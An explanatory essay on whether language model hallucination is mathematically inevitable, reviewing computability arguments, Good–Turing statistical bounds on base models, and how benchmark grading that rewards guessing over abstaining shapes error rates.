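# Is language model hallucination mathematically inevitable, or a product of training incentives?

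## What counts as a hallucination, and what "inevitable" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to the probabilities it assigns to what could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but sometimes they state something false in the same fluent, confident prose. Researchers call a plausible false statement that a model presents as true a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

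Researchers disagree on whether language models must hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a mathematical proof of the claim in its title. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper with the birthday example, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions and replies that "they are not", because a model can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "hallucination" and "inevitable" each have several meanings.

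### Errors, abstentions and hedges

Researchers in machine translation and summarization first used "hallucination" more narrowly, for output that was unfaithful to a source text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of this kind, called a faithfulness hallucination, in which an article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the FDA rejected it. A factuality hallucination is a false claim about the world, regardless of what source the model was given. The dispute over inevitability is almost entirely about factuality hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no clear statistical reason why faithfulness hallucinations have to happen, since if a program can check a summary against the article, it can filter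 out the bad summaries.

Researchers still disagree about how to use the word "hallucination". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The paper also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so. Some researchers prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that patients tell, without intending to deceive, to fill gaps in memory.

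Many errors, such as misspelt words that mislead nobody, are not hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala note that mistakes about things that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, are often called reasoning or arithmetic errors instead. The boundary is vague, and the theorems do not define it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of the 2025 paper, divides all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, then proves results about the errors. In results of this sort, a hallucination is a definite answer that is wrong, regardless of the model's tone.

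An abstention is an explicit non-answer such as "I don't know", and it counts as neither right nor wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, illustrate the grading rules for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Graders mark "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect and a reply that tells the user to search the internet as "not attempted". They also mark a reply as incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, even if the model says it is not totally sure.

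Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would classify that last reply differently. They count only confident errors as hallucinations and treat a wrong answer with an appropriate hedge as a hypothesis for the user to consider. Their definition allows a third option besides answering flatly and abstaining. This option is useful to the extent that hedges match errors, and at present they match only loosely. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A user who ignored every hedged answer would lose a fair number of right ones and keep three quarters of the errors. Because most errors were unhedged, a SimpleQA error rate, which includes hedged errors, probably overstates the rate of confident errors only moderately.

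### Pretraining, post-training and evaluation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The product of these probabilities is the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ of a whole text $x$, and pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training texts. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue. The training data doesn't label sentences as true or false. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the consequence with a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard,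 but if the same predictor writes such sentences unprompted, it describes meals that never happened.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on example dialogues and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a person or another program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites evidence that post-training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which base models pick up from their training text. It can also make the model say "I don't know" more or less often, depending on which responses score well.

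Evaluation is the third part. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. For SimpleQA, a question entered the set only if two people independently arrived at the same answer, and a language model does the marking. Most well-known benchmarks use cruder, binary grading, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so the marking rule also affects the next model. The incentive argument in the Nature paper by Kalai and colleagues depends on this feedback.

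### Calibration

A forecaster or a model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to claims or events match how often those claims are true or those events happen. The statistician A. P. Dawid explained this in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than it sounds. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, as Kalai and Vempala point out, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate wet days from dry ones. Yona and colleagues make the same point about language models. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers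 are wrong.

Researchers can get probabilities from a model in more than one way. Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage with each answer, and the percentages were consistently higher than the models' accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer appeared. For OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was right. The statistical theorems instead concern the probabilities that a base model assigns to the texts themselves, and a base model can be well calibrated in that sense while much of what it writes is false. An assistant can also hallucinate despite a low calibration error. Kalai and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time, so its calibration error is zero.

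### One hundred questions

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 45 |
| Coverage (share of questions with a definite answer) | 90% | 55% |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 30% | 5% |
| Conditional hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly) | 30/40 = 75% | 5/50 = 10% |

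Model A is more accurate, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank it first, but it also gives users six times as many false answers. The conditional hallucination rate is calculated only over the cases where a model fails to produce the right answer. Model A has 40 of these, and in 30 of them it gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports this last figure, with partly correct answers also included in the denominator, for a test of 6,000 hard questions run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Among the first models tested, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their conditional hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which works out to wrong answers on about 39% and 49% of all questions, a ten-point difference that the accuracy scores don't show.

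Published "hallucination rates" can be different fractions. OpenAI uses the name for the plain error rate, and *AA-Omniscience* uses it for the conditional rate. One of the rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, divides by the number of answers attempted, excluding abstentions. By these definitions, model A's hallucination rate on the same hundred replies would be 30%, 75% or 33%, respectively. The conditional rate means little without the accuracy next to it, because it behaves oddly at the extremes. A model with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no abstentions scores 100%, the worst possible rate. A model with no right answers, 10 wrong ones and 90 abstentions scores 10%, the same as model B.

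### Four claims under one word

Someone who writes that hallucination is inevitable may have any of these in mind:

1. Every model is wrong on some possible input.
2. A base model has a positive error rate on the questions it actually meets.
3. No system can be both free of error and fully informative.
4. Deployed assistants will go on hallucinating at rates that matter.

Xu and colleagues prove that hallucination is inevitable on some inputs. They define a ground truth function as a rule that fixes the correct output for every input. Using a diagonal argument, they show that for any computable model there is such a function that the model fails to reproduce on infinitely many inputs. They argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. The theorem does not specify how often anyone would type one of those inputs.

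The claim about base models concerns frequency. Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated base model hallucinates on arbitrary facts at a rate roughly no lower than the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Despite their paper's title, they write that the result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since post-training can lower the rate while making the model less calibrated. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models."

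Avoiding all errors can conflict with being fully informative. Model B gives 25 fewer wrong answers than model A, but also ten fewer right ones. Formal versions of this tradeoff show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

Only the claim about deployed assistants is a prediction about products. No theorem settles it, and what counts as "rates that matter" depends on the use. Expanding an acronym wrongly does less harm than giving the wrong load limit for an elevator.

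Some people mistake a proof of one of the first two claims for a proof of the fourth. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, trace how the computability proofs became grounds for saying that hallucinations "can't be stopped" and that people must "live with them".

Xu and colleagues' theorem and the claim about base models can both hold even if deployed assistants never hallucinate in the ordinary sense of stating falsehoods. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but Xu and colleagues count any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, so their theorem holds for this program and it hallucinates on nearly everything by their definition. Similarly, if post-training made a base model with a 20% error rate reply "I don't know" to everything, the claim about base models would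 still be true of the original model, but the released assistant would have an error rate of zero.

That program is useless because its coverage is zero, but it would still rank well on at least one benchmark. The headline index of *AA-Omniscience* subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model that always abstained would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that is also never wrong. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

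The computability result also doesn't show that products will hallucinate often, even if their models never abstain. It guarantees errors on infinitely many inputs, but as Suzuki and colleagues stress, an infinite set of inputs can have a probability arbitrarily close to zero. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million characters long, and hardly anyone asks one.

The claim about deployed assistants therefore needs another premise. One possibility is that models cannot tell well enough which of their answers are wrong, so they can avoid errors only by withholding many correct answers. Another is that developers could reduce errors by having models abstain more often, but reward guessing instead. The first would be a limit of the technology, at least for now, while the second is a choice. The difference matters for forecasts of AI progress. Extrapolating from models'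 best results gives little indication of how much work people can hand over unattended, because that depends on how often a model is wrong without any sign of it. If the cause is models' limited ability to recognize their own errors, reliability may trail peak capability for a long time, but if the cause is grading, developers could close much of the gap by changing what they reward.

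## The argument from computability: every model is wrong about something

The broadest argument that hallucination is a limit of the technology comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve given unlimited time and memory. Xu and colleagues use it to argue that every language model must get something wrong, whatever its size or training. Three made-up models and a table are enough to explain the core of their proof, but working out what it implies for real models is harder.

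### Models, truths and mismatches

The proof uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Every question and answer is a string, meaning a finite sequence of symbols, and all possible strings can be put in one infinite list $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, for example from shortest to longest. A function from strings to strings is computable if some program can calculate its values, and total if that program eventually finishes on every input. Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a total computable function $h$. This leaves out architecture, parameter count and prompting style, so the result holds for any choice of them. It also leaves out randomness, so the same question always gets the same answer.

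The ground truth function $f$ maps each string $s$ to its one correct output, $f(s)$. The paper calls the set of all pairs $(s, f(s))$ the formal world of $f$. The model trains on pairs from this world, such as "A shark is a mammal" with the label "false", and $h^{[j]}$ is the model after $j$ such examples. The examples contain no errors, and both the supply of examples and the training time are unlimited, so these hypothetical models train under better conditions than real ones.

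A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if at every stage of training there is at least one string that it gets wrong:

$$\forall j \;\exists s:\; h^{[j]}(s) \neq f(s).$$

To avoid hallucinating, a model has to reach a stage, after finitely many examples, at which it answers correctly for every one of the infinitely many possible strings. The question in the paper is whether a fixed training procedure could bring a model to that stage whatever the ground truth function is.

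### The diagonal table

Suppose three models answer questions about how many lighthouses stand on three islands.

| | Island 0 | Island 1 | Island 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 3 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The bottom row is the truth, made by adding one to the bold number on the diagonal in each column. Model 0 is therefore wrong about island 0, model 1 about island 1 and model 2 about island 2. In this example each model is right about the other two islands, but the construction guarantees only that each model makes at least one error.

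Georg Cantor used this trick in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It also works with an endless list of models and an endless list of questions. Theorem 1 in the paper concerns any set of models that a program can list one after another, called a computably enumerable set. For every such set, there is a computable ground truth function on which all the models hallucinate.

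Training doesn't prevent these errors, because each stage of training gets its own row. Xu and colleagues put model $i$ after $j$ examples in row $(i+j)(i+j+1)/2+j$. Row 0 is model 0 untrained, row 1 is model 1 untrained, row 2 is model 0 after one example, and so on, with no stage left out. A model that has seen $j$ examples is in row $j$ or further down. If the examples arrive in the order of the list, the model therefore hasn't seen the question it gets wrong. The examples it has seen don't determine the answer, since the true answer to an unseen question could be anything.

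Theorem 1 covers all existing language models because they run in polynomial time (their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), and a program can list a set of functions that includes every function computable in polynomial time.

Theorem 2 strengthens "at least one error" to "infinitely many". The truth about island $n$ must now differ from the answers of models 0 to $n$. Adding one to the largest of those answers is one way to do this, and gives 5, 4 and 8 in the table above. Model 0 is then wrong about every island, model 1 about every island from 1 on, and model 2 about every island from 2 on. If the list of islands never ends, each model makes infinitely many mistakes.

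Theorem 3 extends the result to every computable model, including ones far slower than any in use. No program can list all the total computable functions and nothing else, because the diagonal function would then be total and computable but missing from the list. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the diagonal argument to one model at a time, treating it as a list with one entry. For every computable model, there is a computable ground truth function on which it makes infinitely many mistakes, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the function may differ from model to model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) instead concludes that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible" after stating that a computable list of all computable models exists, but there is no such list for models as Xu and colleagues define them.

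A corollary is that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that checks its own answers, or reasons step by step before replying, still gives one output for each input, so the whole arrangement is another computable function with its own row in the table. The same is true of a group of models that vote. The corollary rules out removing every error for every possible truth, but self-checking could still remove nearly all the errors that anyone would run into. The paper describes how prompting can help by steering a model towards a faster method. For instance, computing Fibonacci numbers by naive recursion takes exponential time, while storing the intermediate results makes it linear.

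### The halting-problem version

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) starts from undecidable problems, which are yes-or-no problems that no program can answer correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes one of the 2024 paper's main steps as a reduction showing that detecting its own hallucinations is at least as hard for a model as solving the halting problem, so no model can always do it.

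*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar, short proof. Suppose a model could read the text of any program and put more than half of its probability on the correct verdict, "halts" or "doesn't halt", for all but finitely many programs. Someone could write the correct verdicts for those exceptions into a table, then judge any program by checking the table and, if the program wasn't there, taking the verdict the model favoured. This procedure would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can. So there must be infinitely many exceptions.

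In one respect, the halting problem gives a better argument than the diagonal table. Whether a program stops was settled before anyone built the model, so the correct answers weren't chosen to make the model wrong, and no model can get them all right. But no other mechanical method can either, so the argument doesn't show a weakness specific to language models.

The argument also assumes that the model must say whether each program halts. A system could instead run the program for a million steps, answer "halts" if it halts in that time, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would abstain on some programs that do halt.

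Banerjee and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that every stage of a model's operation, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. Undecidability alone doesn't establish this. It implies that a program must fail on some inputs, but the probability of failure depends on how often those inputs occur.

They also appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, similarly infers that there will always be propositions whose truth cannot be determined, and that these inevitably lead to hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues answer this well with the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor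 disproved from the usual axioms of set theory. A model that replies with that information has answered the question correctly.

### Who picks the truth

Theorem 3 shows that for every model there is a possible truth that it gets wrong. The proof constructs this truth from the model's answers, whereas real facts, such as the number of lighthouses on an island, stay the same while developers try one model after another. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular model is wrong about the real world. Similarly, every lottery ticket would lose in some draw, but it doesn't follow that any particular ticket has lost, because nobody chooses the draw after looking at the ticket.

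Theorem 1 is stronger here, since it shows that every existing model makes mistakes about the same truth. No polynomial-time program can compute that truth, because the program would itself be on the list of models and would make no mistakes. Suzuki and colleagues go further and prove that there is one truth about which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. By the same reasoning, that truth cannot be computable. There is little reason to think that the answers to most questions people ask chatbots form a function like this.

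In an appendix, Xu and colleagues prove a positive result that gets much less attention. For any computably enumerable set of total computable functions, some model can learn any function in the set from a finite number of examples and make no mistakes after that. The model can list the functions and always answer with the first one that fits all the examples so far. Eventually the examples rule out every wrong function listed before the right one. The polynomial-time functions form such a set, so computability theory does not rule out a model that correctly answers every question a reasonably fast program could answer. However, the model gets no signal when it has found the right function, and the number of examples it needs could be impractically large.

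The paper's experiments also suggest that limits on computability don't cause real models' errors. To illustrate its positive result, the paper uses the task of returning the character at a given position in a string, which a model can in principle learn perfectly. Five models from the Llama and GPT families were tested between December 2023 and May 2024, and none reliably returned the fifth character when the string had 256 characters or more. These are old models, but no mathematical barrier caused their failures.

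Xu and colleagues list as their first limitation that their theory doesn't account for hallucinations on problems a model can compute. This excludes most of the familiar cases. For example, Kalai and colleagues got wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, though a one-line program can print a birthday. Suzuki and colleagues cite a University of Hong Kong chatbot that hallucinated an answer about how many lifts lead to a particular exit of the local station (it said four), which is also a computable problem.

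### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues assert rather than prove that their result carries over from the formal world to real models, and part of it does not. Real questions often have many acceptable answers, but Suzuki and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when each input has a set of acceptable outputs. However, a real model reads only a limited amount of text at once (8,192 tokens for one of the GPT-4 versions in the tests), and the number of possible inputs below any fixed length is finite. The claim about "infinitely many inputs" is therefore true only of an idealized version of such a model.

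Every model does fail on some possible input. If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, a user can ask it for a reply other than the one it gives to that very request. Whatever the model writes is wrong, yet anyone else who runs it can easily produce a correct reply. Shi and colleagues use a similar example, in which the user asks for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Such failures are fairly trivial, and of little interest to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will get a drug dose right.

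### Must the model answer?

The formal definition normally treats an abstention as an error, but Xu and colleagues relax this in their discussion. They allow a model to refuse any number of questions and grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They still claim that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world.

That claim is true but very weak. Suppose a model works out that Canberra is the capital of Australia from evidence that never states it outright. There is a formal world in which the capital is Sydney, and the model hallucinates in that world even though its answer is correct in ours. Any model that generalizes beyond its examples hallucinates in some formal world. A model that answered only the questions in its (error-free) training data and abstained on all others would avoid this, but it would answer fewer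 questions, a tradeoff that a different family of theorems describes.

One of Xu and colleagues' own experiments gives credit for abstaining. Theorem 4 in their paper applies the diagonal argument to rankings, such as a chart of songs. The model learns how the first $2n$ songs rank against one another, then must say which of two new songs ranks higher. Whatever it answers, the construction ranks them the other way round. To test something like this, Xu and colleagues gave the five models examples of an unfamiliar ordering and asked about strings, some of them not in the examples. The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" if they didn't know, and in the cases with new strings, a model that always answered "unknown" would have passed.

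None of the five did. They tended to answer "unknown" to one statement and "true" to its reverse. When all the strings did appear in the examples, they failed to combine two given comparisons to get a third. Neither failure has much to do with the theorem. A model could have passed the test on new strings just by recognizing that it had no information about them.

### Slow problems and impossible ones

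The paper includes a list of problems on which it considers hallucination guaranteed. Only some of them are impossible to compute.

| Problem | Does an always-correct program exist? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| List all strings of length $n$ made of two letters | Yes | The answer has $2^n$ entries |
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT): can some choice of true and false for $n$ variables make a formula true? | Yes | No polynomial-time method, if P ≠ NP |
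| Presburger arithmetic: is a statement about whole numbers that uses only addition and order provable? | Yes | At least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps in the worst case, for some $c>0$ |
| First-order entailment: does one statement of first-order logic follow from another? | No | Undecidable |

SAT is typical of the slow problems. A program can solve it by trying every combination of values. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, which a laptop can try almost instantly. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$, far too many to try. The guarantee of failure depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved. It applies to the worst formulas of growing length, so many large formulas may still be easy. A "yes" is easy to check by putting the proposed values into the formula. A model that answered "yes" only with values that passed this check, and otherwise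 abstained, would make no errors on SAT.

The undecidable problem in the table, whether one first-order statement follows from another, can still be partly solved by search. If the statement does follow, a proof exists and a long enough search will find it, but if it doesn't, the search may run forever. Here too, a system that abstains when its time runs out can avoid false answers.

The test of the listing problem suggests how far these limits are from the failures of actual models. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo listed all the strings of a's and b's up to length six but failed at length seven, where the full answer has 128 strings and 896 characters, far less text than these models could handle. Exponential growth eventually makes the list too long for any polynomial-time model to produce, but it can't explain a failure at 128 items. The prompt also ruled out replying with a script, though one of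 two or three lines would have solved the problem.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem and dispute its relevance. They ask how likely a user is to meet one of the bad inputs. If users' questions $S$ follow a probability distribution $\mu$, and $F_0(s)$ is the set of acceptable answers to $s$, the hallucination probability of a model $h$ is

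$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr\big(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\big).$$

This number can be very small even when there are infinitely many bad inputs. Suppose we measure the length of questions in blocks of 100 characters, and half of all questions fit into one block, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on. The probability that a question needs more than $k$ blocks is then $(1/2)^k$. If a model answers every question of up to 20 blocks correctly and all of the infinitely many longer ones wrongly, users get a wrong answer about once in a million questions, since $(1/2)^{20} = 1/1{,}048{,}576$. If its errors begin after 30 blocks, the rate is about one in a billion.

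The diagonal construction may guarantee errors only on extremely long questions. In the proof that a single truth defeats every computable model, model number $k$ is certain to fail only from question number $k$ onwards. If both lists run from shortest to longest, certain failure begins with questions about as long as the model's own program. Llama 2, one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, has 70 billion parameters and takes up around 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than any question a user would type. Putting Llama 2 at the top of the list would guarantee errors from the first question, but the truth would then have been chosen to defeat that particular model.

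Suzuki and colleagues also prove that a single training method can make the hallucination probability as small as one likes, for any truth (even an uncomputable one) and any distribution of questions. The theorem assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, but it does assume that the training questions come independently from the same distribution as users' questions, that every training answer is acceptable and that there is enough data. A sufficient amount of data always exists, but specifying it in advance requires some information about how long questions tend to be.

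The proof uses a program that memorizes every training question with its answer. When a new question matches a stored one, the program returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns an empty string. With enough data, the stored questions include almost every question anyone is likely to ask.

"Enough" is an enormous amount. Let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of symbols in the alphabet, $\varepsilon_H$ the hallucination probability one is aiming for and $\varepsilon_T$ the tolerated risk that an unlucky sample of training data spoils the result. Choose a length $n$ that only a small share of questions exceed, at most half of the smaller of the two $\varepsilon$'s. The proof then needs

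$$m > \frac{2|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{\varepsilon_H}\,\ln\frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{\varepsilon_T}$$

training examples. Suppose the alphabet has 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), 99.5% of questions have at most 20 characters, and both $\varepsilon$'s are 1%. The formula gives about $1.7 \times 10^{34}$ examples, and these are absurdly short questions. Language models train on trillions of tokens, which is more than twenty orders of magnitude less.

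A better training method wouldn't help under the same assumptions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that below a certain amount of data, every training method has an average hallucination probability of at least one half for some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions. This threshold also grows exponentially with question length. The result is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If the answers to different questions can be unrelated, training examples don't help with questions outside the training set.

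The reply was meant to show that "wrong on infinitely many inputs" doesn't imply "wrong often", and one valid example is enough for that, however impractical. Suzuki and colleagues are clear that they aren't recommending the memorizer. But the theorem gives very little reason to expect reliable chatbots. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault, not an innate limit. That is true in their framework, but it isn't very comforting if the data that would fix the problem could never exist. Their no-free-lunch result is arguably worse news than the diagonal argument, because it concerns how often a model fails. Developers have to hope that real questions have enough structure for a model to generalize from the examples it gets.

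The memorizer's error rate also depends on how abstention is treated. Its empty string counts as a hallucination unless the empty string happens to be an acceptable answer. If the empty string counted as an abstention instead, the memorizer would have an error rate of zero from its first training example, because all its other outputs repeat correct answers. The $10^{34}$ examples would then increase the share of questions it answers.

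### Retrieval, tools and oracles

Many chatbots can now look things up. Xu and colleagues write that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to models that use external knowledge, because such models get information about the truth from outside their training examples. They leave open how well this scales to real tasks. Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, hold that fact-checking mechanisms cannot eliminate hallucinations.

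The exemption makes sense for a database or a search engine. If its contents change when the truth changes, the model and the database together are no longer one fixed function, which the diagonal construction requires. The exemption makes less sense for a calculator or a code interpreter, which Xu and colleagues mention in the same passage. These work the same way whatever the truth is, so a model with a calculator is still a single computable function with its own row in the table. Such tools make slow or error-prone calculations quick and dependable, but they don't get around the theorem.

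Shi and colleagues formalize the exemption as a theorem, which they call the oracle escape. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical device that instantly and correctly answers every question of some kind, including undecidable ones. They prove that there is a truth on which an ordinary model must hallucinate but a model with an oracle never does. The proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle answers and has the model repeat it. Because the oracle is infallible by definition, the theorem can't show that any real source is infallible, and real sources such as search engines can't solve the halting problem.

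Retrieval is more useful against the storage limit described in the same paper. A finite model can't store an unlimited amount of information that can't be compressed. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be the most common of their limits in practice, and give the example of asking a model to recite a particular paragraph of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* word for word. A retrieval system can look up the paragraph in a database that contains it.

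They also tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on invented scientific facts that it couldn't have known beforehand. With retrieval from a database of these facts, it answered about 98.6% of 1,000 queries correctly. Training the facts into the model without retrieval gave about 81%. But when they added 15% noise to the data, the retrieval system's robustness score was only 76.5%. A hybrid that also trained frequently requested facts into the model scored 92.3%. Retrieval can greatly reduce errors, but its accuracy still depends on the quality of the database and how well the model interprets it.

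Shi and colleagues end by recommending "principled abstention", in which a system states its limits or asks for a suitable tool when a question is beyond its abilities. This is sensible advice, but their claim that hallucination is inevitable depends on counting a refusal as a failure to complete the task.

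## The statistical argument: facts seen once cannot be told from inventions

The computability argument shows that every model makes errors, but not how often. A second body of theory gives an error rate for base models on facts that follow no pattern. It starts from a statistical estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

### Estimating what the data left out

If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 15 are each the only one of their species in the catch, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 15 in 100. The reasoning is that a butterfly picked at random from the catch can stand in for the next one caught. Its species is new to the other 99 only if no other butterfly in the catch shares it, which is true for 15 of the 100.

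The estimate needs no information about how many species exist or how common each one is. With a million independent samples, it falls within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth at least 99% of the time, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in the supplement to their Nature paper.

Kalai and Vempala replaced the butterflies with facts, such as who ate what, when, where and why. If 20% of the posts about meals in the training data report a meal that no other post mentions, then about 20% of future posts about meals will report one that is missing from the training data. A model that predicts text well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to meals it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the unseen meals that took place from imaginary ones, which are far more numerous. When the model writes such posts, about 20% of them will therefore report unseen meals,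 and nearly all of those reports will be false.

In its simplest form, their theorem holds with probability at least 99% over the training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the singleton rate, the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once (Kalai and Vempala call these "monofacts"). Mis is the model's miscalibration, $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of facts and of plausible falsehoods, and $n$ is the number of training documents. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.0003, and the fourth is also small when $n$ is large, which leaves approximately the singleton rate minus the miscalibration.

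Calibration here applies to pieces of information, however they are worded. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in real text. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition because older trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word but produce mostly gibberish.

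Several of the assumptions make the model's task easier. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and nobody asks trick questions to mislead the model. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Lunches come close to this unless people are predictable. If someone eats the same soup at the same counter every day, the model can learn the pattern and be right about lunches that no post mentioned. Arithmetic is the extreme case, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors there. They also concede that the messiness of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

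Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why facts that appear only once may not become rare, even when the training data cover most of the web. Developers work hard to remove duplicate documents, and in many collections that follow a power law, a constant share of the items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. The notes of a public meeting can contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

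The bound can't be raised much either. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorizes the training facts and gives the unseen statements a total probability equal to the singleton rate, spread evenly among them. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. The program would make a poor language model, but it shows that calibration alone doesn't force a higher rate.

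### Generating answers is at least as hard as judging them

The 2023 theorem is about a model that writes unprompted and never abstains, which isn't how people use chatbots. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a version that includes questions and abstentions, deriving it from a more general result about classification.

The task in a hypothetical test is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is valid. Half of the items are real question-and-answer pairs from the training distribution, and the other half pair a question with a wrong answer picked at random. Any language model can take this test without extra training by accepting answers to which it gives a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. If the questions are about birthdays and the answers have a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, and the threshold is 1/364.

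Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the model's error rate on this "is it valid?" test and $\text{err}$ its error rate when it answers the questions itself. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta.$$

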